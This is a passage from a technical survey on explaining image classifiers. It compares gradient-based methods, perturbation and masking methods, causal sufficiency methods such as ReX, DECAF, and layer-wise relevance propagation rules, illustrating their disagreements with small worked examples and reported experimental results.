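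Baehrens and colleagues had already noticed the problem with peaks and suggested using second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes. These can show that a feature matters, but not whether to increase or decrease it, because at a peak either change lowers the score. On a completely flat stretch, the second derivatives are also zero, so they can't show whether the feature matters.

### Small changes and large ones

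These counterexamples count against the gradient only if it is supposed to account for the score. If the question is how a small change would affect the score, 0 is the correct answer at x = 2, because lowering x to 1.9 leaves the score at 1. Similarly, a small step at the peak of the anomaly score has far less effect than the same step elsewhere. The first objection of Bach and colleagues does not apply to this question either, since the effect of a change does not depend on how high the score was to begin with. They concluded only that derivatives at x were not useful for their aim, which was decomposition.

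The usual defence of gradients is therefore that the objections apply only to people who read them as shares. This answers the first objection and the one about saturation, but does not fully answer the second. Someone who asks for the smallest edit that would reverse a decision is asking a contrastive question, and in the two-pixel example they would choose the wrong pixel by following the gradient. The gradient answers contrastive questions reliably only for changes small enough that the slope stays about the same.

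### Noise and averaging

In deep networks, the gradient may describe the effect of only very small changes to pixels. It is constant until a unit switches on or off, and then it jumps. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed a photograph into a slightly noisy copy that people could not distinguish from the original. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. Neighbouring pixels can also have very different derivatives, which makes the heatmap look speckled. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, this effect, called gradient shattering, grows with network depth.

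SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, computes the gradient for about 50 copies of the image, each with different random noise added, and averages the results. They recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the maps consistently more coherent than those from plain gradients, but they judged this by eye because they had no correct maps to compare with. They also admit that the speckles might be faithful, because the network might depend on scattered pixels.

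Averaging also changes the question, because the average of the gradients is the gradient of the mean of f over all noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad therefore estimates how this mean score would respond to a small change in the image. In the saturation example at x = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 1 puts about 16% of the copies below x = 1, where the slope is 1, so the averaged slope is 0.16. With a standard deviation of 0.25, almost no copies fall that low, and the averaged slope is practically 0. The figure of 0.16 is thus an average over a neighbourhood whose size the user has chosen. It differs from both the effect of a small change to the original input, which is 0, and the share of 1 that integrated gradients assigns.

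Taking absolute values before averaging keeps the fluctuations that averaging is meant to remove. For example, slopes of 5 and −5 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 5. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that noise can also push pixels outside the valid range, for instance by making a white pixel brighter than white. The network's response to these impossible images adds more noise to the map.

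The idea of averaging nearby gradients is older than SmoothGrad. Baehrens and colleagues suggested it in 2009 for a different purpose, to reduce the influence of single outliers in the training data.

### Sensitive directions

Small changes can also involve many pixels at once. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (Sengupta and Anastasio, 2026) ranks directions, or patterns of change across the whole image, by their effect on the predicted probabilities. It combines the gradients of the log probabilities of all classes into a matrix F, the Fisher information. A small change δ shifts the predicted probabilities by approximately ½ δᵀFδ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The directions with the largest effect are the leading eigenvectors of F.

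For a classifier with three classes, at most two independent directions in pixel space change the differences between class scores to first order, even if the image has 65,536 pixels. With two classes there is only one, the gradient of the difference between the two scores.

Sengupta and Anastasio then split the image, not the score, into a part along the most sensitive directions and a remainder. They warn against treating the remainder as "globally irrelevant or causally uninvolved". The two-pixel example shows why, if we take its score to be the difference between two class scores. For the image (2, 1), the only sensitive direction is pixel 1, so the sensitive part is (2, 0) and the remainder is (0, 1). Removing the remainder lowers the score from 3 to 0, which leaves the two classes tied.

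Tests of the method used chest X-rays, retinal scans and brain images with artificial signals. Each test replaced 1% to 3% of an image's pixels with random noise, choosing either the pixels with the largest values in the sensitive part or those with the smallest values in the remainder. Replacing the pixels chosen from the sensitive part harmed the classifiers more, and the gap was larger than for six other heatmap methods. Replacing pixels with noise is not a small change, so this result suggests that local sensitivity can be informative about changes somewhat larger than those it is guaranteed to describe.

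The six methods did not include a plain gradient heatmap. With two classes, as in the chest X-rays and brain images, the sensitive part is the gradient of the score difference multiplied by a single number, so a gradient heatmap of that difference would have ranked the same pixels as most sensitive. The harm done by replacing those pixels is therefore evidence in favour of the plain gradient too, but the size of the gap is not, because it also depends on the pixels chosen from the remainder, which a gradient heatmap does not have.

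## Removing, replacing and editing parts of an image

Gradients are reliable only for small changes, but many contrastive questions are about large ones, such as whether a network would still recognise a rooster without its comb. Editing the photograph and running the network again answers such a question directly. There are too many possible edits to try them all, so every method needs a way to choose among them. It also needs a way to fill the space left by anything it removes.

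### Covering and masking

The simplest method is occlusion, which Zeiler and Fergus (2014) applied to deep networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the network's output at each position. An occlusion heatmap shows how far the score falls:

drop at a position = f(x) − f(x with the square at that position)

Occlusion involves no optimisation. A drop of 3 means that covering this spot with this square lowers the score by 3, and a square of another size can give a different map. Suppose a network can recognise a rooster from either the comb or the wattle under the beak alone. A small square covers only one at a time, so the score stays high everywhere, but a square large enough to cover both lowers it. Occlusion is also slower than computing a gradient. In a comparison by Lei You, a coarse seven-by-seven grid takes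 49 runs of the network per image.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let an optimisation choose the region. A mask gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel, 0 replaces it with something else, such as a blurred version, and values in between mix the two. The deletion version looks for the mask that minimises

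f(masked image) + λ × (amount removed)

The first term rewards a low score, the second rewards a small region, and λ sets their relative weight. A preservation version instead removes as much of the image as possible while keeping the score high.

The search produces a region and a claim about it, for instance that blurring it makes the score drop sharply, which one more run of the network can check. The result is weaker evidence that no smaller region would have had the same effect, because the search follows a gradient and can stop at a local optimum. An unrestricted search can also find scattered specks that happen to change the network's output, so Fong and Vedaldi penalise ragged masks.

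### What suffices and what must be absent

Dhurandhar and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, search for a pertinent positive and a pertinent negative. The pertinent positive is a minimal part of the image that still gets the original class on its own. The pertinent negative is a minimal addition that would change the class. Both searches minimise the size of the part or addition, with a penalty that applies until the network returns the required class. An optional term keeps the result close to images that a second network, trained on ordinary examples, can reproduce.

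The pertinent negative of a handwritten 3, for example, might be the two strokes on the left that would turn it into an 8. A heatmap of the ink cannot show these missing strokes, and covering blank paper with more blank paper does not change the score. The pertinent negative is evidence that the network would have classified the image differently if the strokes had been there, but not that they were the only strokes that mattered. Binder points out that an image can have many pertinent positives and negatives, which somebody then has to combine.

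A classification is harder to explain when the label is that something is absent. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern discuss brain scans labelled "no tumour". A tumour could have appeared anywhere in the brain, so there is no obvious way to rank the pixels. They propose that an explanation should include pixels from all the likely sites, with values that rule out a tumour there. Since tumours look light on these scans, a grid of dark patches would be enough if the gaps were too small for the smallest tumour. This method wouldn't explain "no cat", because cats come in too many colours.

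### Borrowing from other images

*Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal et al., 2019) replaces parts of one image with parts of another. Given a photograph of a crow and one of a magpie, the method searches for the smallest number of regions to copy from the magpie into the crow so that the network classifies the edited image as a magpie. Ideally, it would copy only the white plumage.

The method swaps cells in a grid of features that the network has computed from each image, rather than pixels. The result therefore supports the claim that the later layers would have produced the answer "magpie" if these cells had come from the magpie image. Pasting the corresponding pixels into the photograph may not have the same effect, because each cell depends on a larger area of the image. Using a different magpie image may also change which regions the method selects.

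A generative model, which turns a list of numbers called a code into an image, can produce the edit. One first finds a code that reproduces the photograph, then searches for the nearest code whose image the classifier assigns to the other class. The edited crow should still look like a bird, with white patches that follow the feathers. But the nearest code may also give it a longer tail, in which case the change to "magpie" doesn't show whether the plumage or the tail was responsible. One would have to edit them separately to find out.

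### When either of two parts is enough

The methods disagree most clearly about redundant parts. Take the score

f(x) = the larger of x₁ and x₂

for the image (1, 1), and let removing a pixel mean setting it to 0. As with the smaller of 1 and x₁ + x₂ earlier, removing either pixel alone leaves the score at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

Occlusion with a one-pixel square gives a drop of 0 everywhere, so it marks neither pixel. The deletion mask minimizes a loss that is 1 if nothing is removed and 2λ if both pixels are removed, so it marks both if λ is less than ½. The preservation mask and the pertinent positive each need only one pixel, and it can be either one. All of these results are correct, because the methods test different edits.

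Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual cause that deals with such cases. In the version that Chockler and Halpern use, the values of a set of pixels are an actual cause of a classification if they meet three conditions:

1. The pixels have these values, and the network gives this classification.
2. Giving the pixels some other values changes the classification, possibly while some other variables stay fixed at their actual values.
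3. No smaller set meets the second condition.

If the network outputs "yes" when the score is 1, pixel 1 alone fails the second condition because the output stays "yes" without it. Pixels 1 and 2 pass together, and neither would pass alone, so the pair is the cause. Each pixel is part of the cause even though removing it alone would not have changed the output.

Keeping other variables fixed matters only when changing one variable affects another. Chockler and Halpern give the example of two coupled pixels, where the second has power but stays dark as long as the first is lit. The classifier outputs "active" if either is lit. Switching off the first pixel lets the second light up, so the output stays the same. If the second is held dark, as it actually was, switching off the first changes the output, so the first pixel correctly counts as the cause under the definition. In an ordinary image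 file, editing one pixel leaves the others unchanged, so fixing them makes no difference.

Chockler and Halpern define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the classification regardless of the other pixels. At least one pixel in the set must be part of an actual cause. Pixel 1 and pixel 2 are each an explanation on their own. Chockler and Halpern compare this to an election in which three people vote for a candidate who needs only one vote, so any one of the votes explains the victory. A rival definition by Mothilal and colleagues accepts only the three votes together, which Chockler and Halpern find unintuitive. Similarly, the ears and nose in a photograph of a cat may be one explanation, and the tail and hind paws another.

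Two versions of a paper on image classifiers turn these ideas into a number for each pixel, called its responsibility. In the earlier one, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define it as 1/(k + 1). Here k is the smallest number of other pixels that one must mask first, without changing the classification, so that masking this pixel does change it. The later version, by Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, defines responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel. For two pixels with value 1, the definitions give opposite results:

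| Score | Actual causes | Explanations | Responsibility of each pixel (2025) | Responsibility of each pixel (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the larger of x₁ and x₂ | both pixels together | either pixel alone | ½ | 1 |
| x₁ × x₂ | either pixel alone | both pixels together | 1 | ½ |

The first definition gives high values to pixels that are necessary for the classification, and the second gives high values to pixels that can produce it with few other pixels. Neither definition divides the score among the pixels, because the score is always 1, while the responsibilities add up to 1 in some cases and 2 in others.

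### How ReX finds a sufficient set

Computing exact causes is infeasible for real photographs. The 2025 version shows that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently as images get larger. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues therefore built ReX, a tool that looks for an approximate explanation using only the network's answers. It proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles and run the network with every combination of them masked.
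2. Give each rectangle a responsibility, and divide the important ones into four again. If two rectangles are needed together, keep one intact while dividing the other.
3. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels, or when all four have the same responsibility.
4. Repeat with 20 random starting divisions and average the results into a map.
5. Mask the whole image, then restore pixels in order of responsibility until the network gives its original answer.

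The last step guarantees that the pixels are sufficient, because the network has just classified them correctly with everything else masked, but it doesn't guarantee that the set is minimal. The published algorithm still computes responsibility with the 1/(k + 1) formula, although the 2026 paper defines it the other way. This discrepancy matters less than it might, because the algorithm uses the map only to choose the order in which it restores pixels.

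In one photograph, a person stands in front of a bus and hides its middle. The rear tyre alone is enough for the classification "bus", while the front tyre is enough only with a small piece of the rear one. In a photograph of a starfish, ReX finds four separate sets of pixels that each suffice, so redundancy also occurs outside toy examples.

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other methods on three networks and four collections of images. Because the other methods only rank pixels, the researchers applied the last step of ReX to each ranking and measured how much of the image the network needed. The table gives averages for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps of a late layer, weighted by gradients. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs when parts of the image are covered, and RISE averages over many random masks.

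| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNext | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| RISE | 10.3% | 6.2% | 33.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 40.6% | 34.1% | 47.1% |

ReX needed the smallest area on every network and collection. The paper's summary figure of 3% to 5% of the image holds only for ResNet50 and ConvNext; the averages for the vision transformer range from 14% to 22%. Comparing methods by area also favours ReX, because it was built to find small sufficient sets of pixels. A method that divides the score among pixels won't necessarily rank first the ones that would restore the classification soonest.

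Other measurements are more mixed. On images with an added black patch, about 97% of ReX's pixels lay outside the patch with ResNet50, compared with 85% to 92% for the other methods. On one collection with outlined objects, 64% of ReX's pixels fell on the object, twice the share of the next-best method. On another, Grad-CAM (67%) and LIME (65%) did slightly better than ReX (62%). ReX took about 6 seconds per image in total, and Grad-CAM took about 4.

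A sufficient set of this kind is only guaranteed to produce the classification when all the other pixels are masked. Take the score x₁ − x₂ + x₃ for the image (1, 1, 1), and let the network answer "yes" if the score is above ½. With the other two pixels masked, pixel 1 gives a score of 1, so it is sufficient by the 2026 definition. But restoring pixel 2 lowers the score to 0 and changes the answer to "no". Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, which can require an explanation to hold under every partial covering of the image, pixels 1 and 3 would both be needed.

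Real networks respond to pixels like the second one. On one of the collections of photographs, ResNet50's confidence averaged 1.22 times its confidence in the complete image while Chockler and colleagues restored the pixels in ReX's order. Some of the pixels restored last must therefore have lowered the network's confidence in the class.

### What to put in the gap

Everything so far depends on what replaces the removed part. For the classifier 3x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ and the image (0, 4, 1), setting pixel 2 to 0 lowers the score by 4, setting it to 2 lowers it by 2, and setting it to 5 raises it by 1. Covering a black cat's fur with a black square barely changes the image, so the test can miss that the network relies on the fur. A network might even give a completely masked image the same class as the original. The explanation under the 2026 definition is then the empty set, because no pixels are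 needed.

In tests on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with separate parts, the method of removing parts affected how important each part appeared. Each bird's parts were ranked by how much the score changed under one kind of removal. This ranking was compared with rankings based on two other kinds, which painted over the part from its surroundings or with background texture. The correlation, averaged over three networks, was only 0.32, compared with 0.91 when both rankings used the collection's own way of removing parts.

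The altered image may also be unlike anything in the network's training data. A grey square adds four sharp edges and a flat surface, and a black disc may look like a wheel. If the score falls, the cause may be the missing information or the object that replaced it. Binder raises this problem both for pertinent positives and negatives and for methods that remove regions in every combination, where the resulting images may be outliers. ReX is especially prone to it because it tests a few per cent of the pixels with the rest of the image masked.

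Chockler and Halpern admit that treating pixels as independent is unrealistic, because an image with a cat's ear in one place should have an eye below it. Chockler and colleagues reply that covering the ear leaves the pixels of the eye unchanged, and that a photograph of a partly hidden cat is a valid image. This is a good argument that the edit is a clean intervention, but a network can still respond to a valid image in a way that tells us little about how it classifies ordinary photographs.

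Blurring the region avoids sharp edges, and averaging over many random replacements avoids dependence on a single colour. But strong blur is also unusual in photographs, and random pixels are even more so. Training the network on images with grey patches could make them no longer unusual inputs, but the explanation would then apply to a different network.

### Infill from a generative model

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang et al., 2019) uses a generative model to replace the removed region with content that fits its surroundings. If the region contained a bird, the model might continue the branches and sky behind it. The classifier then receives an image much closer to its training images, and one can average its output over several fillings.

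The drawback is that the answer now depends on what the generative model has learned. If its training data included many roosters, it may fill the gap above a rooster's head with a new comb. The classifier's score then stays high, so the comb appears not to matter.

Suppose two pixels have the same value in every training image, so a good generative model fills in a missing one by copying the other. For the score x₁ × x₂ and the image (1, 1), setting either pixel to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0. Infilling either pixel instead restores the original image, so the score doesn't change. With infill, a classifier that depends on both pixels therefore gives the same results as one that depends only on the larger of the two.

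The infilled result still correctly shows whether a region gave the network information that the rest of the image did not already imply, but it is a poor guide to which pixels the network uses. A developer who suspects that a network relies on the comb would do better to replace it with bare skin or plain sky, even though the rooster will look odd. If several kinds of replacement lead to the same conclusion, that conclusion is less likely to be an artefact of any one of them.

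### What happens on the way to the edited image

DECAF, a method that You introduced in August 2026, takes an existing pair of images and tracks how the difference between their scores develops. The pair x⁺ and x⁻ might show the same dog on two backgrounds. Both start as the same uninformative image, such as a blur, and become visible in matching stages. At each stage t, DECAF records the difference between the two scores, r(t), which equals d once both images are fully visible.

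If the size of d reaches a chosen threshold, every r(t) with the same sign as d counts as evidence, and every r(t) with the opposite sign counts as contradiction. If d is smaller than the threshold, there is no final effect to agree or disagree with, and the whole response counts as fragility. Averaged over stages and pairs, the three add up to the total response:

average of |r(t)| = evidence + contradiction + fragility

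DECAF can detect an effect of a redundant pixel that a plain before-and-after comparison misses. If the score is the larger of x₁ and x₂, then (1, 1) and (0, 1), where pixel 1 is missing, both score 1, so the final difference is 0. But if both images start at (0, 0) and pixel 1 is revealed first, they become (1, 0) and (0, 0), with scores of 1 and 0, so r is 1. Once pixel 2 appears, r returns to 0. DECAF counts this temporary response as fragility. If pixel 2 appears first, or if both pixels brighten together, r is 0 throughout and DECAF detects no effect. The name "fragility" is misleading here, since a classifier with a backup is sturdier than one without. You acknowledges that the category does not show what caused the response.

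In tests on simple rendered scenes, You trained 30 networks so that changing the wall colour would preserve, remove or reverse the effect of an object's colour. Contradiction correlated at 0.96 with how often the predicted labels swapped, while the total response correlated at −0.04. This is good evidence that contradiction can distinguish an effect that reverses from one that only weakens.

The larger test used ImageNet-9, which shows objects from nine broad classes on exchanged backgrounds. The 72 networks were 24 existing ones and 48 that You trained on four versions of the data to vary how much they relied on backgrounds. Without using DECAF, You also labelled each network's behaviour on an image. For example, a network showed contradiction if a new background made it switch to the background's class. It showed fragility if exchanging the background had almost no effect but damaging it,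 such as by blurring it or adding noise, did have an effect. Among 8,289 comparisons between cases with nearly the same total response, DECAF's largest component matched an observed behaviour 96.4% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the total response alone.

The gap is less impressive than it sounds. A single number provides no basis for choosing among three labels, so 35% is close to chance. The result also comes from only 32 of the 72 networks. The agreement is partly built in, because the fragility label and DECAF's own category both require a final difference below 0.02.

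On the separate task of finding images where the network relied on the background, evidence scored 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The plain final difference scored 0.96, as You expected, since the label was itself based on a change in the final prediction. Among pairs with almost no final difference, You reports 0.88 for fragility and 0.43 for the total response. This is puzzling because the two are equal by definition for such pairs. The paper may have computed the total over a wider set of responses.

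You's most useful result for other methods may be that the path between the images affects the measurements. Revealing the same pairs region by region, instead of gradually sharpening the whole image, increased the total response by about 80%. Evidence hardly changed, but fragility more than quadrupled. Rankings of the networks by total response were almost unrelated between the two paths, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.26 for two kinds of background exchange. Rankings by evidence were much more stable, at 0.86 and 0.77. A claim that one network responds more to backgrounds than another can therefore depend on how the experimenter revealed the images, even when the images are the same.

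## Dividing the score among pixels by relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) answers the decompositional question. It starts with the score at the output, divides it among the units of the last hidden layer, divides each unit's share among the units below, and continues down to the pixels. The total stays the same in every layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the score.

### Passing the score back

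LRP first runs the network forwards and records the output of every unit. On the way back, as Bach and colleagues describe it, each unit sends a message, which is just a number, to every unit that feeds into it. The messages a unit sends must add up to its own share, and its own share is the sum of the messages it receives from above. It follows that

f(x) = sum of shares in the last hidden layer = … = sum of pixel shares

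Bach and colleagues liken this to a conservation law. It is completeness, applied at every layer.

LRP passes a unit's share of the score unchanged through the step that replaces negative results with 0, then divides it among the terms of the weighted sum. It therefore needs no derivatives and works even for units whose output jumps. The step still affects the unit's share, because the share depends on the unit's output.

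### Four rules for one unit

Conservation does not specify how a unit divides its share. Let R be the share, and let z₁, z₂, … be the terms of the weighted sum, each of which is an input times its weight. The basic rule divides R in proportion to the terms:

message to input i = zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + …) × R

The messages can become very large when the terms nearly cancel. With terms of 100 and −99.9 and a share of 1, the messages are 1,000 and −999. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a positive number ε to the denominator, or subtracting it if the sum is negative, but part of the share is then lost.

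The alpha-beta rule handles the positive terms z⁺ and the negative terms z⁻ separately:

message to input i = (α × zᵢ⁺ / sum of z⁺ − β × zᵢ⁻ / sum of z⁻) × R, with α − β = 1

Inputs with positive terms together receive α times the share, and inputs with negative terms together lose β times the share. The positive-weights rule, or z⁺-rule, is the special case α = 1 and β = 0, in which negative terms have no effect. Its name fits networks whose inputs are never negative, because a term is then positive only if its weight is positive.

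The table applies the four rules to a unit with a share of 2 and the terms 6, 2 and −6.

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 2 | −6 | 2 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 2 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 2 and β = 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Positive weights | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The alpha-beta rule conserves the total here because the unit has terms of both signs. With only positive terms, nothing would offset the doubled share, so implementations need an exception for that case. Bach and colleagues originally wrote the rule with a plus sign and weights that add up to 1, such as ½ and ½. Those weights would give input 3 a positive message of 1, although its term counts against the unit. Later papers use the minus sign.

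If the weighted sum includes a constant, the constant can take part of the share, as it did in networks A and B. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading this part over the inputs if necessary, while Montavon and colleagues treat positive constants as extra units with their own shares.

### Two answers for two pixels

A network with two pixels and two hidden units is enough to make the rules disagree about which pixel matters more:

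h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − 0.5x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂), f = h₁ + h₂

For the image (1, 2), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 2, so the score is 3. The basic rule and the positive-weights rule both give h₁ a share of 1 and h₂ a share of 2. Both also pass h₂'s whole share to pixel 2, the only input to h₂. But the rules differ in how they divide the share of h₁, whose terms are 2 and −1.

| Rule | h₁ to pixel 1 | h₁ to pixel 2 | h₂ to pixel 2 | Share of pixel 1 | Share of pixel 2 |
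|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Positive weights | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Both pairs of shares add up to 3, but they rank the pixels in opposite order. The basic rule gives pixel 1 everything it added to h₁ and reduces pixel 2's share by the amount it took away. The positive-weights rule gives pixel 1 only what remained of h₁ after that reduction and subtracts nothing from pixel 2's share.

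Neither result violates the definition of LRP. Bach and colleagues stress that they define the method by a set of constraints, not by an algorithm, and that algorithms with different results can satisfy the same constraints. Both rules also satisfy a further constraint they mention, that an input with a larger positive term should not receive a smaller message.

Montavon and colleagues show that conservation rules out little. Giving every pixel the same share conserves the score, and so does giving the whole score to the first pixel. In the two-pixel image, the shares would be 1.5 and 1.5, or 3 and 0. Forbidding negative shares as well would exclude neither division. Montavon and colleagues conclude that nobody can list in advance every property that makes a heatmap meaningful, and that the remaining properties have to come from the choice of algorithm.

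### Gradient times input

In networks whose units only add up weighted inputs and replace negative results with 0, the basic rule amounts to multiplying each pixel's value by the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. In the two-pixel network, both hidden units are on, so the derivative is 2 for pixel 1 and −0.5 + 1 = 0.5 for pixel 2. Multiplying these by the pixel values 1 and 2 gives 2 and 1, the same shares as the basic rule.

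This works at any depth. Suppose the share of each unit in some layer is its output times the derivative of the score with respect to that output. This is certainly true at the top, where the derivative is 1. For a unit that is on, the output equals the sum in the denominator of the basic rule, so the two cancel, and the message to each input is

input × weight × derivative at the unit

An input's messages sum to the input times its derivative, because gradient backpropagation sums these same products of weights and derivatives. A unit that is off has a share of 0 and sends nothing.

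If the network has no constants, one can therefore use sensitivities to divide the whole score among the pixels. With constants in the denominators, the basic rule still equals gradient times input, but the pixel shares no longer add up to the score. Bach and colleagues' first objection to gradients, that the slope at an image has no direct relationship to the score, does not hold for a ReLU network without constants, because there the score is the sum of each pixel's value times its slope.

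Because of this equivalence, however, LRP's basic rule gives noisy shares if a deep network's gradient is noisy. The other rules usually give clearer heatmaps because they depart from the gradient, but this also means they need some other justification.

### Deriving the positive-weights rule

Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues introduced in 2015, was meant to provide one. Its starting point is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its slopes there. If the function is 0 at that point, called a root, the expansion divides the function's value among its inputs:

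share of input i = slope for input i × (actual value − value at the root)

This is difficult to apply to a whole network because finding a root means solving an optimisation problem, and a person may be unable to tell the nearest root from the original image. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand the share of one unit at a time, as a function of the units directly below it.

For h₁ in the two-pixel network, the function to divide is 2x₁ − 0.5x₂, which equals 1 at (1, 2). The derivation reduces only the inputs with positive weights, all by the same fraction, until the unit is just about to switch off. Here that means lowering pixel 1 to 0.5 and leaving pixel 2 alone. The root is (0.5, 2), and the shares are

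pixel 1: 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1

pixel 2: −0.5 × (2 − 2) = 0

These are the messages of the positive-weights rule. For a unit with more inputs, let t be the fraction by which the derivation reduces its inputs. Their positive terms then fall by a total of t × sum of z⁺. This total must equal the unit's share R, so t = R / sum of z⁺. Each input's term falls by t × zᵢ⁺, which is its message under the rule.

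The root serves as a reference, so choosing a different root gives a different rule and different shares. The supplement to the paper shows that the basic rule results from reducing all inputs towards 0. The root is then (0, 0), and h₁ contributes 2 and −1 to the pixels. A third option, if inputs can take any value, is the nearest root, which is about (0.53, 2.12) here. It gives shares of 0.94 and 0.06, in proportion to the squared weights. Pixel 2 now gets a small positive share of a unit that it inhibits, because it could have been brighter and inhibited the unit more.

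For the pixels themselves, Montavon and colleagues use a rule that compares a pixel with the darkest possible value if its weight is positive and with the brightest possible value if its weight is negative. A black pixel can therefore count as evidence, for instance for a white digit on a black background.

Repeating the derivation in lower layers requires knowing how a unit's share depends on the units below it. Samek and colleagues write the share as the unit's output times a positive factor, which they treat as constant. The factor depends on the unit's output, but they argue that this dependence is very weak because two nested sums dilute it. The derivation also assumes that no unit has a positive bias, since such a unit might have a positive output even when all its inputs are 0, and so have no root.

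### What the derivation leaves to the user

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that this theory does not justify the heatmaps. They prove that the procedure reduces to gradient times input if the root of each unit stays the same when its inputs change slightly. If the roots change with the inputs, the theory allows virtually any explanation, because the shares in the layer below also depend on how the roots change.

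In the two-pixel network, the root of the basic rule is (0, 0) for every image. The root of the positive-weights rule changes with the image, from (0.5, 2) for this one to (0.55, 2.2) if pixel 2 were 2.2.

Sixt and Landgraf also point out that a first-order expansion of a ReLU network is exact only if the image and the root lie in the same region of constant gradient. The usual version of deep Taylor decomposition does not check whether they do. In tests with a small network, many of the roots lay outside the image's region.

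These results show that Taylor's theorem cannot justify preferring the positive-weights rule, because the theorem does not determine which root to use. They do not show that the rule's shares are wrong. Montavon and colleagues justify their choice of root by saying that a good root removes the detected object while changing as little else as possible. In the example, (0.5, 2) is much closer to the image than (0, 0), but closeness alone would favour the nearest root, which gives yet another division.

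Users have often chosen rules by how the heatmaps look. Samek and colleagues recommend α = 2 and β = 1 partly because these values produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". In the comparisons by Montavon and colleagues, which included two ImageNet networks, the same values did well on CaffeNet, gave maps that were too sparse on GoogLeNet, and produced a lot of negative relevance for handwritten digits. Samek and colleagues accept that no single rule works equally well for all models and datasets.

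Judging a heatmap by its appearance is unreliable because an odd heatmap may correctly describe an odd network. When deep Taylor decomposition placed much of the relevance for a scooter on the busy street behind it, Montavon and colleagues wrote that the scene had confused both the network and the heatmapping procedure. The heatmap alone could not show how much each contributed to the problem. Many papers instead use deletion experiments, which provide a measurement, but one based on changes to the image.

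The comparison a user has in mind is a better reason for choosing a rule. Someone who wants to know what each pixel added or took away relative to a completely dark image can defend the basic rule, while someone who wants to credit only the inputs that kept a unit on has a reason to use positive weights. Neither can present the result as the only correct division of the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists modified backpropagation rules among the hidden choices that researchers need to report so that readers can interpret their results.

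### When the last layers stop mattering

A rule can also fail to explain the class score it divides. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that heatmaps from several popular rules hardly depend on the network's later layers. These layers distinguish between classes, so the heatmap for "Persian cat" can look almost the same as the one for "King Charles spaniel".

The cause is repeated averaging. Under the positive-weights rule, each unit divides its share among the units below in fractions that are never negative. Suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its share to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes 40% to the first unit below and 60% to the second. Suppose also that one class starts with its whole score in the first unit and another starts with its whole score in the second.

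| Layers passed | First class, share in first unit | Second class, share in first unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 3 | 58% | 56% |
| 5 | 57% | 57% |

After five layers, the starting point has almost no influence on the proportions. Only the total still differs, and rescaling the heatmap for display usually removes that difference. Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input into a multiple of the same vector.

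They tested this on 200 images with a six-layer network and two much deeper ones, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. One experiment compared heatmaps for the correct class and a random class, using a similarity measure that is 1 for identical images. Methods with the problem scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Another experiment replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and the heatmaps from the affected methods barely changed. A third began the backward pass with two random sets of shares and measured how similar they became. All the methods tested except the basic rule and one other reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the same proportions.

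The alpha-beta rule also converged with the common values α = 2 and β = 1, despite its negative messages. Larger values can prevent convergence, but Sixt and colleagues found that they produce rather noisy heatmaps.

The other exception was DeepLIFT, a related method that propagates differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged, as their theory predicted. This is strong evidence that the lack of interaction between positive and negative contributions causes the convergence.

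### The replies

One response was to use the basic rule in the last, densely connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the layers below. Sixt and colleagues found that the resulting heatmaps for VGG-16 did change when they randomised the weights. But the later layers could only make whole areas of the heatmap stronger or weaker, not select different details within them. Combining the rules did not solve the problem on ResNet-50. Subtracting the heatmaps of other classes made the results more specific to a class but did not remove the convergence.

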